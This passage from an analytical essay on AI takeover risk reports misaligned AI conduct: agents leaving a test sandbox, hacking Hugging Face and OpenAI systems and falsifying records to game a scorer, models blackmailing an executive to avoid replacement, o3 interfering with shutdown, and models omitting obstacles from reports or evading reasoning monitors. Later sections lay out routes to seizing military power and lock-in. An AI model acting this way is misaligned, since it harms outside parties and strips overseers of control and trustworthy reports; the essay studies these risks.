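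The same search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They hoped to find records there of earlier ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. They left their test environment, found login credentials exposed on the internet, and broke into the company's servers on 11 July. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker events.

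Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators never found out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of a cluster of computers there. A security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of this by the end of that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance.

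### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. Most agents had several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
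| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they didn't check its motive labels in detail.

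The central finding is better supported than the percentages because it also explains what the agents did. They already knew how to produce the correct flags, so an answer key would have been little use to them, yet they kept working for days on ways to make those flags look honestly earned.

For the Agency premise, this is good evidence that current agents can pursue an outcome for days, and that a group of them can continue a project after the agent that started it has stopped. The group did less well at acting as a single planner. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Some lost sight of their own task and worked on whatever the group seemed to need.

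The agents knew their instructions ruled out what they were doing, so their goals were misaligned. The goals also seem to have been fairly narrow. An agent wanted to pass one test, or to help others pass theirs, before its budget ran out. Two-thirds of the sample did want infrastructure or credentials for general use, as instrumental convergence predicts, but the published reasoning shows no sign that they wanted these things for anything beyond the test.

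The incident is most informative about Payoff, even though no agent was considering a takeover. An agent with an impossible task had no better lawful option than to report failure, and it expected to score nothing for that. So even a slim chance of fooling the scorer was worth pursuing, unless the agent was strongly averse to cheating and hacking.

OpenAI's figures fit this account. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's planned remedy follows the same logic. The company is adding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, so that they gain something by staying within the rules.

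The agents' aversions were real but weak. Many noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could use a hacked email account to ask a researcher for access to some data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, even though the agents were willing to break into a company's servers.

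That veto also bears on whether the agents sought control over people. Almost everything they tried to control was a machine, a password or a record. They did deceive people when a person or a company's checks directly blocked them, for example by giving malicious code a harmless-sounding description. But Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands. These all appear to have been small trials, and the agents' reasoning behind them concerned the automated scorer. By the rule above, the agents in this incident sought control to finish a task, on a very large scale and with little regard for the people affected.

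Because of the same indifference, no agent warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Dwarkesh Patel had argued that a conspiracy of AI systems would collapse as soon as one of them reported it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, he said the incident had proved him wrong. He thinks part of the reason is that the agents were nearly all copies of one model with similar instructions, so if one was willing to join, the others probably were too.

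### A warning, or a badly run test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents' motives were much more worrying than anything on record six months earlier. A typical cheating agent used to work alone for minutes or hours, perhaps editing the tests that checked its code. These agents worked together for days on projects that might have taken weeks. They gathered resources without a definite use in mind, and some gave up their own chances for the group's benefit. On Seizure, she thinks a more capable swarm could keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and eventually take power from there.

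Other experts see an engineering failure. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said the security around them was extremely lax, and that they communicated because they had been rewarded for it in training. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack an example of negligence.

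OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. According to a reader who quotes the report, OpenAI trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. The company had also left out safeguards that it applies to its products. In a later experiment, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

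But Misra's explanation and Cotra's warning are compatible. If ordinary commercial training makes agents cooperate in crimes when a task is impossible, that is a reason to worry about the next model trained that way. As Cotra points out, training also can't have reinforced the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face before. They combined habits from training with new planning to deal with a scorer they had read about.

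The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a more radical objection in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, arguing that an agent is only a language model prompted in a loop. After thousands of steps, he says, the system will probably have drifted from its original purpose, as a message does in a game of telephone. He also distrusts the quotations that alarmed readers. Studies have found that a model's written reasoning sometimes has little to do with how it reached its answer, and that a model is more likely to imitate science fiction about dangerous AI when its prompt mentions that it is an AI.

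Newport's warning about written reasoning should lower confidence in the table of motives and in any claim about how the agents felt about sacrifice. It weakens the main account less, because that account also relies on what the agents did. They built traps to study the scorer, shared the results and tried to falsify the evidence they expected the scorer to read. The comparison with a game of telephone fits the agents that drifted into general work for the group, but not the ones that kept improving the same technique for days.

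His original post also implied that the swarm was a standard arrangement in which one agent delegates steps to others. In an update on 1 September, he acknowledged that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate agents, which found each other. He added that their communication may have been somewhat predictable if OpenAI had tuned the model to cooperate.

The test required hacking, which might have made the agents behave differently than they would in ordinary work. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an agent also left its test environment and cheated on a biology task when a necessary tool was missing or broken. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question by rerunning the incident with other tasks, because the company has closed off access to the main model.

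Cotra finds it reassuring that the agents hardly thought about people, but she doubts that this would last. They planned around an automated scorer because that is what the paper described. If the paper had described humans checking the results, she expects the agents would have studied and deceived those humans instead. That is plausible for a model that can also hold a tactful conversation, but it is still a guess, because nobody has tested it.

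After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* reports three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A miscommunication had left the test environment open to the internet, so the agents didn't need to break out, and they hacked real systems while doing the hacking tasks they had been given. Here too, the agents took control in pursuit of a task. The low rate suggests that most runs stay within bounds even when the barriers are missing. It is weaker evidence about agents that can recruit each other, because one discovery at OpenAI drew in hundreds of agents.

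### Tests designed to tempt a model

Accidents show what agents do under conditions nobody chose carefully, whereas controlled tests let researchers change one condition at a time. Some researchers have used these tests to look directly for attempts by agents to control people.

The best-known study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces. In one scenario, the model handles email for a company and has a goal such as advancing American industry. It learns from the messages that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

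In variations of the scenario, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict with the company's goals, and some did so when there was a conflict but no threat of replacement. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

Unlike the Hugging Face incident, this is a clear case of an AI seeking control over a person. But the percentages don't estimate how often this would happen in a real workplace, because the designers deliberately closed off the harmless ways for the model to achieve its goal and put the compromising emails where it would read them. In terms of the Payoff premise, they made the lawful option nearly worthless and the unlawful one easy. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

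It also isn't clear whether the models believed the scenario was real. When Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs, against 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This makes the behaviour look less like role-play, but it also means that later models may behave better partly because they suspect a test. Anthropic's next generation of models did behave far better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released three months after the study, hardly ever misbehaved in these scenarios, but it often remarked that someone seemed to be testing it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour became somewhat more common. So the improvement was probably real, but smaller than it appeared from the raw scores.

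Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested in 2025 whether models would allow people to switch them off. In the experiment, a model worked through simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

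This looks like the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot, but o3 had also been told to finish the problems and may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to doing so. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority over the problems, o3 complied every time. Palisade later found that the results depended heavily on wording, though some models still resisted under fairly clear instructions. Stopping a shutdown overrides a person's decision, but in the version that DeepMind examined, the model seems to have been trying to finish its task, with no sign that it valued its own survival or wanted to control anyone.

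Neither experiment shows which goal produced the behaviour. In a July 2026 study of reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found a way to distinguish two goals that usually lead to the same action. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one action and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the action the grader would reward.

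This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a concern with the grader itself, though the Olmo 3 result is evidence against this. It also helps explain why the Hugging Face agents went to great lengths to get a high score in an evaluation, where the score no longer changes the model. Cotra's explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast is that developers would discard a model that tried hard only when it expected a reward, because it would be useless to customers. The models they keep have a habit of chasing high scores, even when the score has no effect on them.

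In Højmark's experiment, a model chooses whom to please but does not seek control over anyone. The experiment is evidence about whether an AI's goals are misaligned, which is only half of the Goals premise. Wanting a grader's approval is a misaligned goal, but its scope is usually narrow.

### The newest models

Results for the models of late 2026 are mixed. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper model Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, they were more likely to omit from their reports an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, also records that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at getting past monitors that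 read its reasoning.

Fewer improper actions would normally be good news about a model's goals, but researchers learn less from a model's good behaviour when it recognises tests more often, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these results shows a model seeking power over people. An agent that doesn't report a missing file, for example, is misleading its user about a task.

Other accounts describe models that the public can't use. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been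 hard to contain or control in tests.

These accounts deserve some weight, because the employees have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and a company loses money when it cancels a release. But they don't include the test designs or numbers needed to judge what the models were trying to do. Trouble staying within authorised tasks could mean more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, or something closer to an attempt to control people.

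In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the models' training. It judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

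This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but not very reassuring about their successors, because the judgement that the risk is low rests mainly on what the models can't do. It has to be made again each time they improve. If the risk had been low because the models had safe goals, a more capable model with the same goals might be safe too.

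## Whether an AI could take control of the world and keep it

If the models of July 2026 were safe mainly because they were weak, we need to know how strong an AI would have to be to seize control. That depends on the strength of its opponents. An AI that could have defeated every army of 1990 might lose to the armies of 2035, especially if those armies had good AI systems. Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* criticises much discussion of takeover for treating the practical obstacles to gaining such an advantage superficially.

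To take and keep control of the world, AI systems would need to control some combination of AI development, industry, armed forces and political decisions. Arguments for the Seizure premise mostly start with AI development, where AI systems already do a lot of the work, while arguments against it mostly concern armed forces, where AI systems do much less.

### From an AI company to hard power

Computers can run many copies of an AI at once, which gives it an advantage no human conspirator has had. Bales lists superior numbers among the claims that the argument for AI power relies on. In a hypothetical example, if a company ran 100,000 copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as a person for all 168 hours of the week, they would do as much work as 4.2 million people working 40 hours each. Extra copies help less with physical work, since even a million engineers can't make concrete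 set faster or learn how a new missile flies without test launches.

Copies of an AI help most with work done on computers, which includes much of AI research. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how faster AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. To use invented figures again, if the best systems double in ability every year, a company three months ahead has systems about 19% better than its rivals'. If AI research speeds up until they double every month, the same three-month lead makes them eight times as good. Cotra thinks a company a few months ahead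 at the right time would have a good chance of ending up with AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued with Yudkowsky about whether one AI could suddenly race ahead of the world, and he thinks history is evidence against it. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he writes that the vast majority of innovation has come in small steps, spread across many industries and places, and that most of the world has gained from even the biggest inventions because people share them. The AI industry has fitted this pattern so far, since its leaders have stayed close together. That might change if a company kept its best systems for its own use, which Cotra considers plausible.

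Such a lead would belong to the company, so an AI would first have to take it from the people who run the company. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes Cotra's account of how this might happen, written after Cotra investigated the Hugging Face attack. In that account, the company hands more and more work to its agents, until a rogue group of them fully controls its operations and the development of later systems. Whoever trains the next model can shape its goals, so the rogue group would gain an ally with each new model, when it might otherwise have faced a replacement. By that time, Cotra writes, governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems, and the group could seize hard power, meaning power backed by force.

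An AI could plausibly take control of an AI company, because almost everything such a company does happens on computers. It is much more doubtful that the AI could then gain hard power. An AI company has no army, so whoever controls it can control a country only if that country already relies on the company's systems for defence.

Amodei warns that a swarm could take over the internet in six to twelve months, but that would fall well short of taking control of the world. The swarm he describes would be as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, and would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and gives no probability. That would be among the costliest disasters in history, but less than the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The swarm could stop payments and shut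 down hospitals, and people would die. But governments would still command their police and soldiers, and could send them into the data centres. Amodei expects the scale of possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

### Three routes to military power

Jake Steckler, now a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms as a US Army company commander. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

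He argues that an AI would have to overcome armed forces by taking over their weapons, building its own, or getting them not to fight. The United States has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of military aircraft and hundreds of warships. People operate most of this equipment, guard it physically and keep it off the internet. In the usual story, the AI takes over drones and other systems that the military has already put under AI control. For an AI to take control of such a large force this way, the military would first have to replace much of its equipment with technology that doesn't exist yet. Even drones sold as "AI-enabled" are still flown mostly by pilots, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

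Armed forces also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the system for commanding American nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler's longer study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), finds that the military mostly uses AI in narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These applications have made American airstrikes in Iran faster and more numerous, but haven't fundamentally changed how the country fights.

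An AI that built its own arsenal would need factories, which it could construct, capture or persuade people to run. Steckler shows how hard this is even for the US government, which has money and legal authority. To mass-produce autonomous drones, the government would need far more manufacturing capacity, as well as substitutes that nobody makes yet for Chinese components. An AI would face the same shortages, but it might not have to hide its work, since a company that sells robots can build factories openly.

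An AI might need very little hardware to keep armed forces from fighting it. It could use threats, extortion or persuasion to get political leaders to order their forces to stand down, or it could gain control of something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that resistance seemed too risky. A large army offers no protection if its soldiers obey an order to surrender. But the soldiers might disobey, and to control the whole world, the AI would need to succeed in every country with a serious military.

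Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he argues that the worst scenarios are improbable by default because they require so many unlikely things to happen together. Five steps that each have an independent 80% chance of success do have only a 33% chance of all succeeding. But his three routes are alternatives, so only one has to work. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one would work is 27%.

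Success at the different steps also depends on shared abilities, so an AI able to solve the manufacturing problem would probably be good at persuading generals too. Steckler's evidence is strong against the assumption that the AI systems of the next few years would have many easy paths to power, but it is less relevant to a superintelligence that had decades to prepare.

### Dependence before any attempt

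People may remove Steckler's obstacles for their own reasons before any AI tries to take control. Cotra compares the situation to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. If other countries have armies run by AI, each country will need AI to defend itself, until every military depends on it completely, even if nobody plotted this. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the same kind of pressure could cost people their influence over the economy and the state, without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems.

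This would give a patient AI another reason to wait, because its chance of success would rise as armed forces handed over more of their work.

Steckler replies that the handover would be slow, and that the world would learn more about AI risk along the way. This is a reasonable forecast for peacetime, but it depends partly on there being no great war. He finds in his study that a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of the barriers to adoption, because political leaders would pay for research, shorten reviews and get support at every level for promising AI tools. Some industrial and technical limits would remain.

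Readers can therefore test a takeover scenario by asking which armed forces could still fight with their AI switched off on the date of the AI's attempt. If most of them could, the scenario needs a convincing account of how the AI defeats them. If almost none could, Steckler's figures for troops and bases are little help in predicting who would win.

### Ruling people or trading with them

An AI that could overpower people would still need a reason to rule them, such as needing their labour or fearing what they might do. Bales uses "Goldilocks zone" for the range of ability in which an AI is strong enough to get power over people but weak enough to have a reason to want it.

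If AI improves fairly continuously, some systems should pass through a stage where they can overpower humanity but still need it. That stage may not exist, though, because any AI able to overpower humanity might already be able to manage without people. It might also be short, so that an AI would dominate people for a few years and then leave them alone, especially if its goals were narrowly scoped.

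The Goldilocks zone would be wider if an AI's abilities were uneven. Bales notes that an AI could be strong in the ways needed to seize power and weak in others. An AI that excelled at planning and persuasion but had few robots would need people to dig mines and repair power lines. Current AI is developing roughly this way, with software well ahead of machines that act in the physical world, so the zone probably exists.

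Even inside the zone, an AI would have reason to use force only if it expected to gain more from force than from trade. Suppose trading with people would bring it 40 units of useful output a year, and ruling them would bring 100 if nothing went wrong. If it had a 70% chance of winning a war that destroyed half the output, force would bring 35 units a year on average, and the AI would do better to trade. If it had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only a quarter of the output, force would bring about 71, which is more than trade would.

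Several things could make war a bad choice for an AI. Bales expects that people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If no system had a decisive strategic advantage, people might also form alliances with some AI systems against others. Trade can also make war less likely, because a war would interrupt it. But Bales cites research by the economists Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many others can raise it because each partner is easier to replace. Having many advanced AI systems in the world may therefore protect people less than hoped. People could find allies among the systems, but the systems could also trade with each other and no longer need people.

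Trade wouldn't guarantee people's freedom either, because an AI could use economic pressure to get power over them without fighting. It also wouldn't protect them from an AI that only wanted the resources they live on. Bales suggests that even a selfish AI might leave people the Earth and use the rest of the galaxy if they had sufficiently destructive weapons and could still retaliate after a first strike.

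### Whether AI systems would act together

Hanson bases another objection on economists' research into what goes wrong when one person (the principal) hires another (the agent). Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often get extra pay or do less than the principal wants. Hanson says this large literature has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still limited and modest.

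Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to manage a kingdom. It's far from obvious that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off, and Hanson suspects they would leave the child better off. He was answering Christiano's scenario, in which society gradually loses control to many AI systems, but the objection also applies to sudden takeovers.

Edward V became king of England in 1483, at the age of twelve. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months. This shows that a principal's safety depends on what the agent could get away with, though it doesn't show that clever advisers are more dangerous than stupid ones. In the usual economic models, an agent can be lazy or overcharge but can't seize the business, because courts and police enforce the contract. Those models wouldn't apply to an AI that could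 defeat the police.

The condition "other things being equal" also excludes a lot. Hanson's own list of factors that make agents harder to manage includes hidden actions and easy coordination among agents. The owners of the logistics company will find it harder to check an AI's work as it gets better at the job than they are. They can use another AI to check it, but that works only if the two systems don't cooperate against them.

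Cotra thinks that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. Bales says the prospects for such cooperation depend on whether the systems can reason well enough to manage it, whether people have anything to offer them, and whether the systems have better ways of making agreements with each other than with people.

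The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents can organise themselves in large numbers, but nearly all of those agents were copies of one model with similar instructions. The two military systems would find it harder, because they would have to agree in secret how to divide the world, and each would have to trust the other to keep the bargain once people could no longer punish either of them. Either government could offer to reward its own system for exposing the plot. Bales also suggests that AI systems that care about people might build safeguards for them. But Cotra expects developers to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, so the systems may have more in common than two rival governments do.

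There is good evidence that copies of a model cooperate with each other, but it is still speculation that models with different goals would. Anyone who relies on AI systems to keep each other in check should therefore count the number of different models rather than the number of agents, because ten million agents running on two models may behave more like two parties than ten million.

### What keeping control requires

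An AI that had seized control would have to maintain itself. Processors wear out, and power stations need fuel and parts. If a fifth of an AI's processors failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would have about a third of them left after five years. To make new ones, it would need mines, chemical plants, chip factories and ships in many countries.

Until robots could do all of this work, the AI would depend on people, who could go on strike or sabotage their machines. An AI that killed everyone too early would destroy its own supply chain. Permanence may therefore require more advanced technology than Seizure, and a careful AI would put off its attempt until it had that technology or was sure it could make people work.

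It would also have to deal with rivals, including surviving governments, other AI systems and anyone who tried to build a new one. Even a small yearly risk of losing control adds up over time, as these calculated figures show:

| Yearly chance of losing control | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
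| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

No human government has come close to controlling the whole world permanently. Rulers die, and their heirs want different things. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes death as a natural limit on how long any set of values can last. An AI would not face the same limit, because it doesn't age.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the most detailed case that control could last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve complex goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They call this lock-in.

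Part of the argument relies on ordinary digital storage. A computer can keep several copies of a file, compare them and correct any that differ. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03%. More copies and frequent checks make that chance far smaller.

Forethought describes how an AGI could enforce a constitution. Its makers would store copies of its neural weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in several places. As later systems learned and changed, the makers could reload the original to check whether those systems still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, to rule on what the US Constitution means.

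This account is convincing about how to preserve a file but less so about how to preserve what an AI does, because the original would have to judge successors that might be far more capable than it was. People have the same problem when they check AI systems today. The original's goal might also give no clear answer in situations its makers never imagined. An AI could avoid having to judge a more capable successor by never building one, but that would be safe only if nobody else could build a more capable AI either.

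The institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe would last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. An AI that had just taken over one country would be in a much weaker position. The possibility of lock-in therefore makes the Permanence premise more likely if the AI's seizure of the world is complete, but does little to support the premise if the seizure is partial.

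### The logistics company

The logistics AI begins with a small part of one industry and no control over AI development, armed forces or political decisions. It could stop food deliveries to a region and demand something in return. The government could then freeze the company's accounts, seize its trucks and have soldiers drive them, and many of the company's own drivers would probably help. Acting alone, the AI would have almost no chance of seizing a country, let alone the world. That chance is too low even for the version with an unlimited goal and no aversion to crime, which needs only a 5% chance of success, so it would do better to continue its normal work.

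The danger would be greater if the same model also ran the ports, the rival carriers and the army's supplies. Each customer might have made a sensible purchase without knowing how much the others relied on that model. If the model's copies acted together after ten years of this, the government might have no trucks to send and nobody who remembered how to plan the routes by hand.

To keep control, the AI would need people to make its fuel, tyres and spare parts. Its developer would probably want to replace the model several times in five years, so the AI would also need to influence how the developer trained the next model, or have a successor that happened to want the same thing. An AI with the five-year goal would need to keep control only until the deadline, but one that wanted endless growth would have no deadline, so its risk of losing control would have to be close to the figure in the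 bottom row of the table.

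## Whether an AI ruler would serve narrow ends

An AI that took and kept control of the world might still use that control well. Many takeover stories leave out this possibility because the AI in them has such an odd goal that a bad outcome seems obvious. But there is a serious argument that the outcome would be bad, based on how many different things people care about.

### Values with many parts

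In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He was open to a future that didn't look human, such as a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thought such a civilisation would exist only if something worked to create it, and that most possible goals would lead to a dull future.

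Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one part of human values and keeps the rest. Without boredom, a mind might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Without the wish for feelings to be about something real, it might enjoy the feeling of helping a friend without ever helping anyone. If it placed no value on conscious experience, it might fill the universe with machines that make real discoveries nobody is there to enjoy. He wasn't sure this last case was possible, and he accepted that people could lose some parts of their values without losing everything.

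One reply is that any intelligent mind would get bored, because trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient agent explores only while it is likely to find something better, and then sticks with the best option it has found. The human taste for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution. The logistics AI would test new truck routes until the tests stopped turning up better ones, and then keep using the best route without getting bored.

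### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a mathematical version of this argument. In its model, a person cares about *L* features of the world, such as health, leisure and clean air, but gives a robot a goal that includes only *J* of them. More of any feature is better for the person, but resources are limited, so past some point increasing one feature means reducing another. The robot keeps changing the world to score higher on its goal.

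If the robot ever reaches a final state, every feature that its goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose the goal doesn't mention clean air and some clean air remains. The robot could score higher by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to raise a feature the goal does include, so it hasn't reached a final state.

This might be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very low. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person always ends up worse off than any given level. One is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad. Under some technical assumptions, this holds if people get less and less benefit from putting more resources into any one feature. The other is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do that much harm.

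Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each of these has a score, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. If revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each (these figures are invented), the total is 16. An algorithm that counts only revenue and engagement could raise the total to 20 at first, by bringing all four scores to 5. But it would keep increasing revenue and engagement, and if no score can go below zero, it would end with those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

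The paper also describes two ways to avoid the harm. The first is to require the robot to leave unchanged every feature that its goal doesn't mention. With a suitable goal, any increase in the robot's score then benefits the person. The second is for the person to keep rewriting the goal to emphasise whatever matters most at the time. This works as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the rewriting.

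An AI that had taken over would no longer let anyone change its goal. The theorem is therefore more worrying when applied to an AI ruler than to an ordinary AI product, whose developers can change its goal when they see the results.

However, the theorem covers only goals that give the omitted features no weight. A language model is trained on text about nearly everything people value, so its goals may give some weight to most of these things. Whether a small weight would help people depends on the form of the goal.

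### The logistics AI as ruler

Suppose the logistics AI rules the world and has 100 units of resources to divide. It puts *x* units into what its objective counts, such as trucks and warehouses, and *y* units into everything else people need, such as homes and hospitals. People need both, so let their welfare be √(*xy*). An even split gives them the maximum welfare, 50.

| What the AI maximises | Units for freight (*x*) | Units for everything else (*y*) | Human welfare |
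|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare itself | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9√*x* + 0.1√*y* | 98.8 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 0.9 log *x* + 0.1 log *y* | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.9*x* + 0.1 log *y* | 99.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 |

If the AI maximises 0.9*x* + 0.1*y*, where *x* is the number of units spent on freight and *y* the number spent on people's other needs, each unit it moves from those needs to freight gains 0.9 and loses 0.1, so it moves them all. Giving people's other needs more weight wouldn't help unless they counted at least as much as freight. An AI that maximised 0.51*x* + 0.49*y* would still spend nothing on them.

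Logarithms change the result because each further unit adds less than the one before. Once freight has 90 units, the AI does better to spend the next one on people, even though it cares nine times as much about freight. People end up with 60% of the highest welfare they could have, so the Narrow use premise would arguably be false in this case.

A small concern for people protects them only if the AI gets less and less out of its other aims, such as freight, as it puts more into them. In the last row of the table, the AI values each extra unit for people less as they get more, but it values every extra unit for freight the same. It gives people about a tenth of a unit, and would give them the same amount if it had a million units to divide.

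A firm limit could also protect people. If the AI had to leave at least 40 units for everything else, it would put 60 into freight even with the objective 0.9*x* + 0.1*y*, and welfare would be about 49.

Nobody knows which of these forms a future AI's goals would take. If training had given the logistics AI the goal of unlimited growth, its rule would probably look like the second row of the table. If its goal were only a high reported profit for five years, it would have little use for most of the world's resources.

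### How close is close enough

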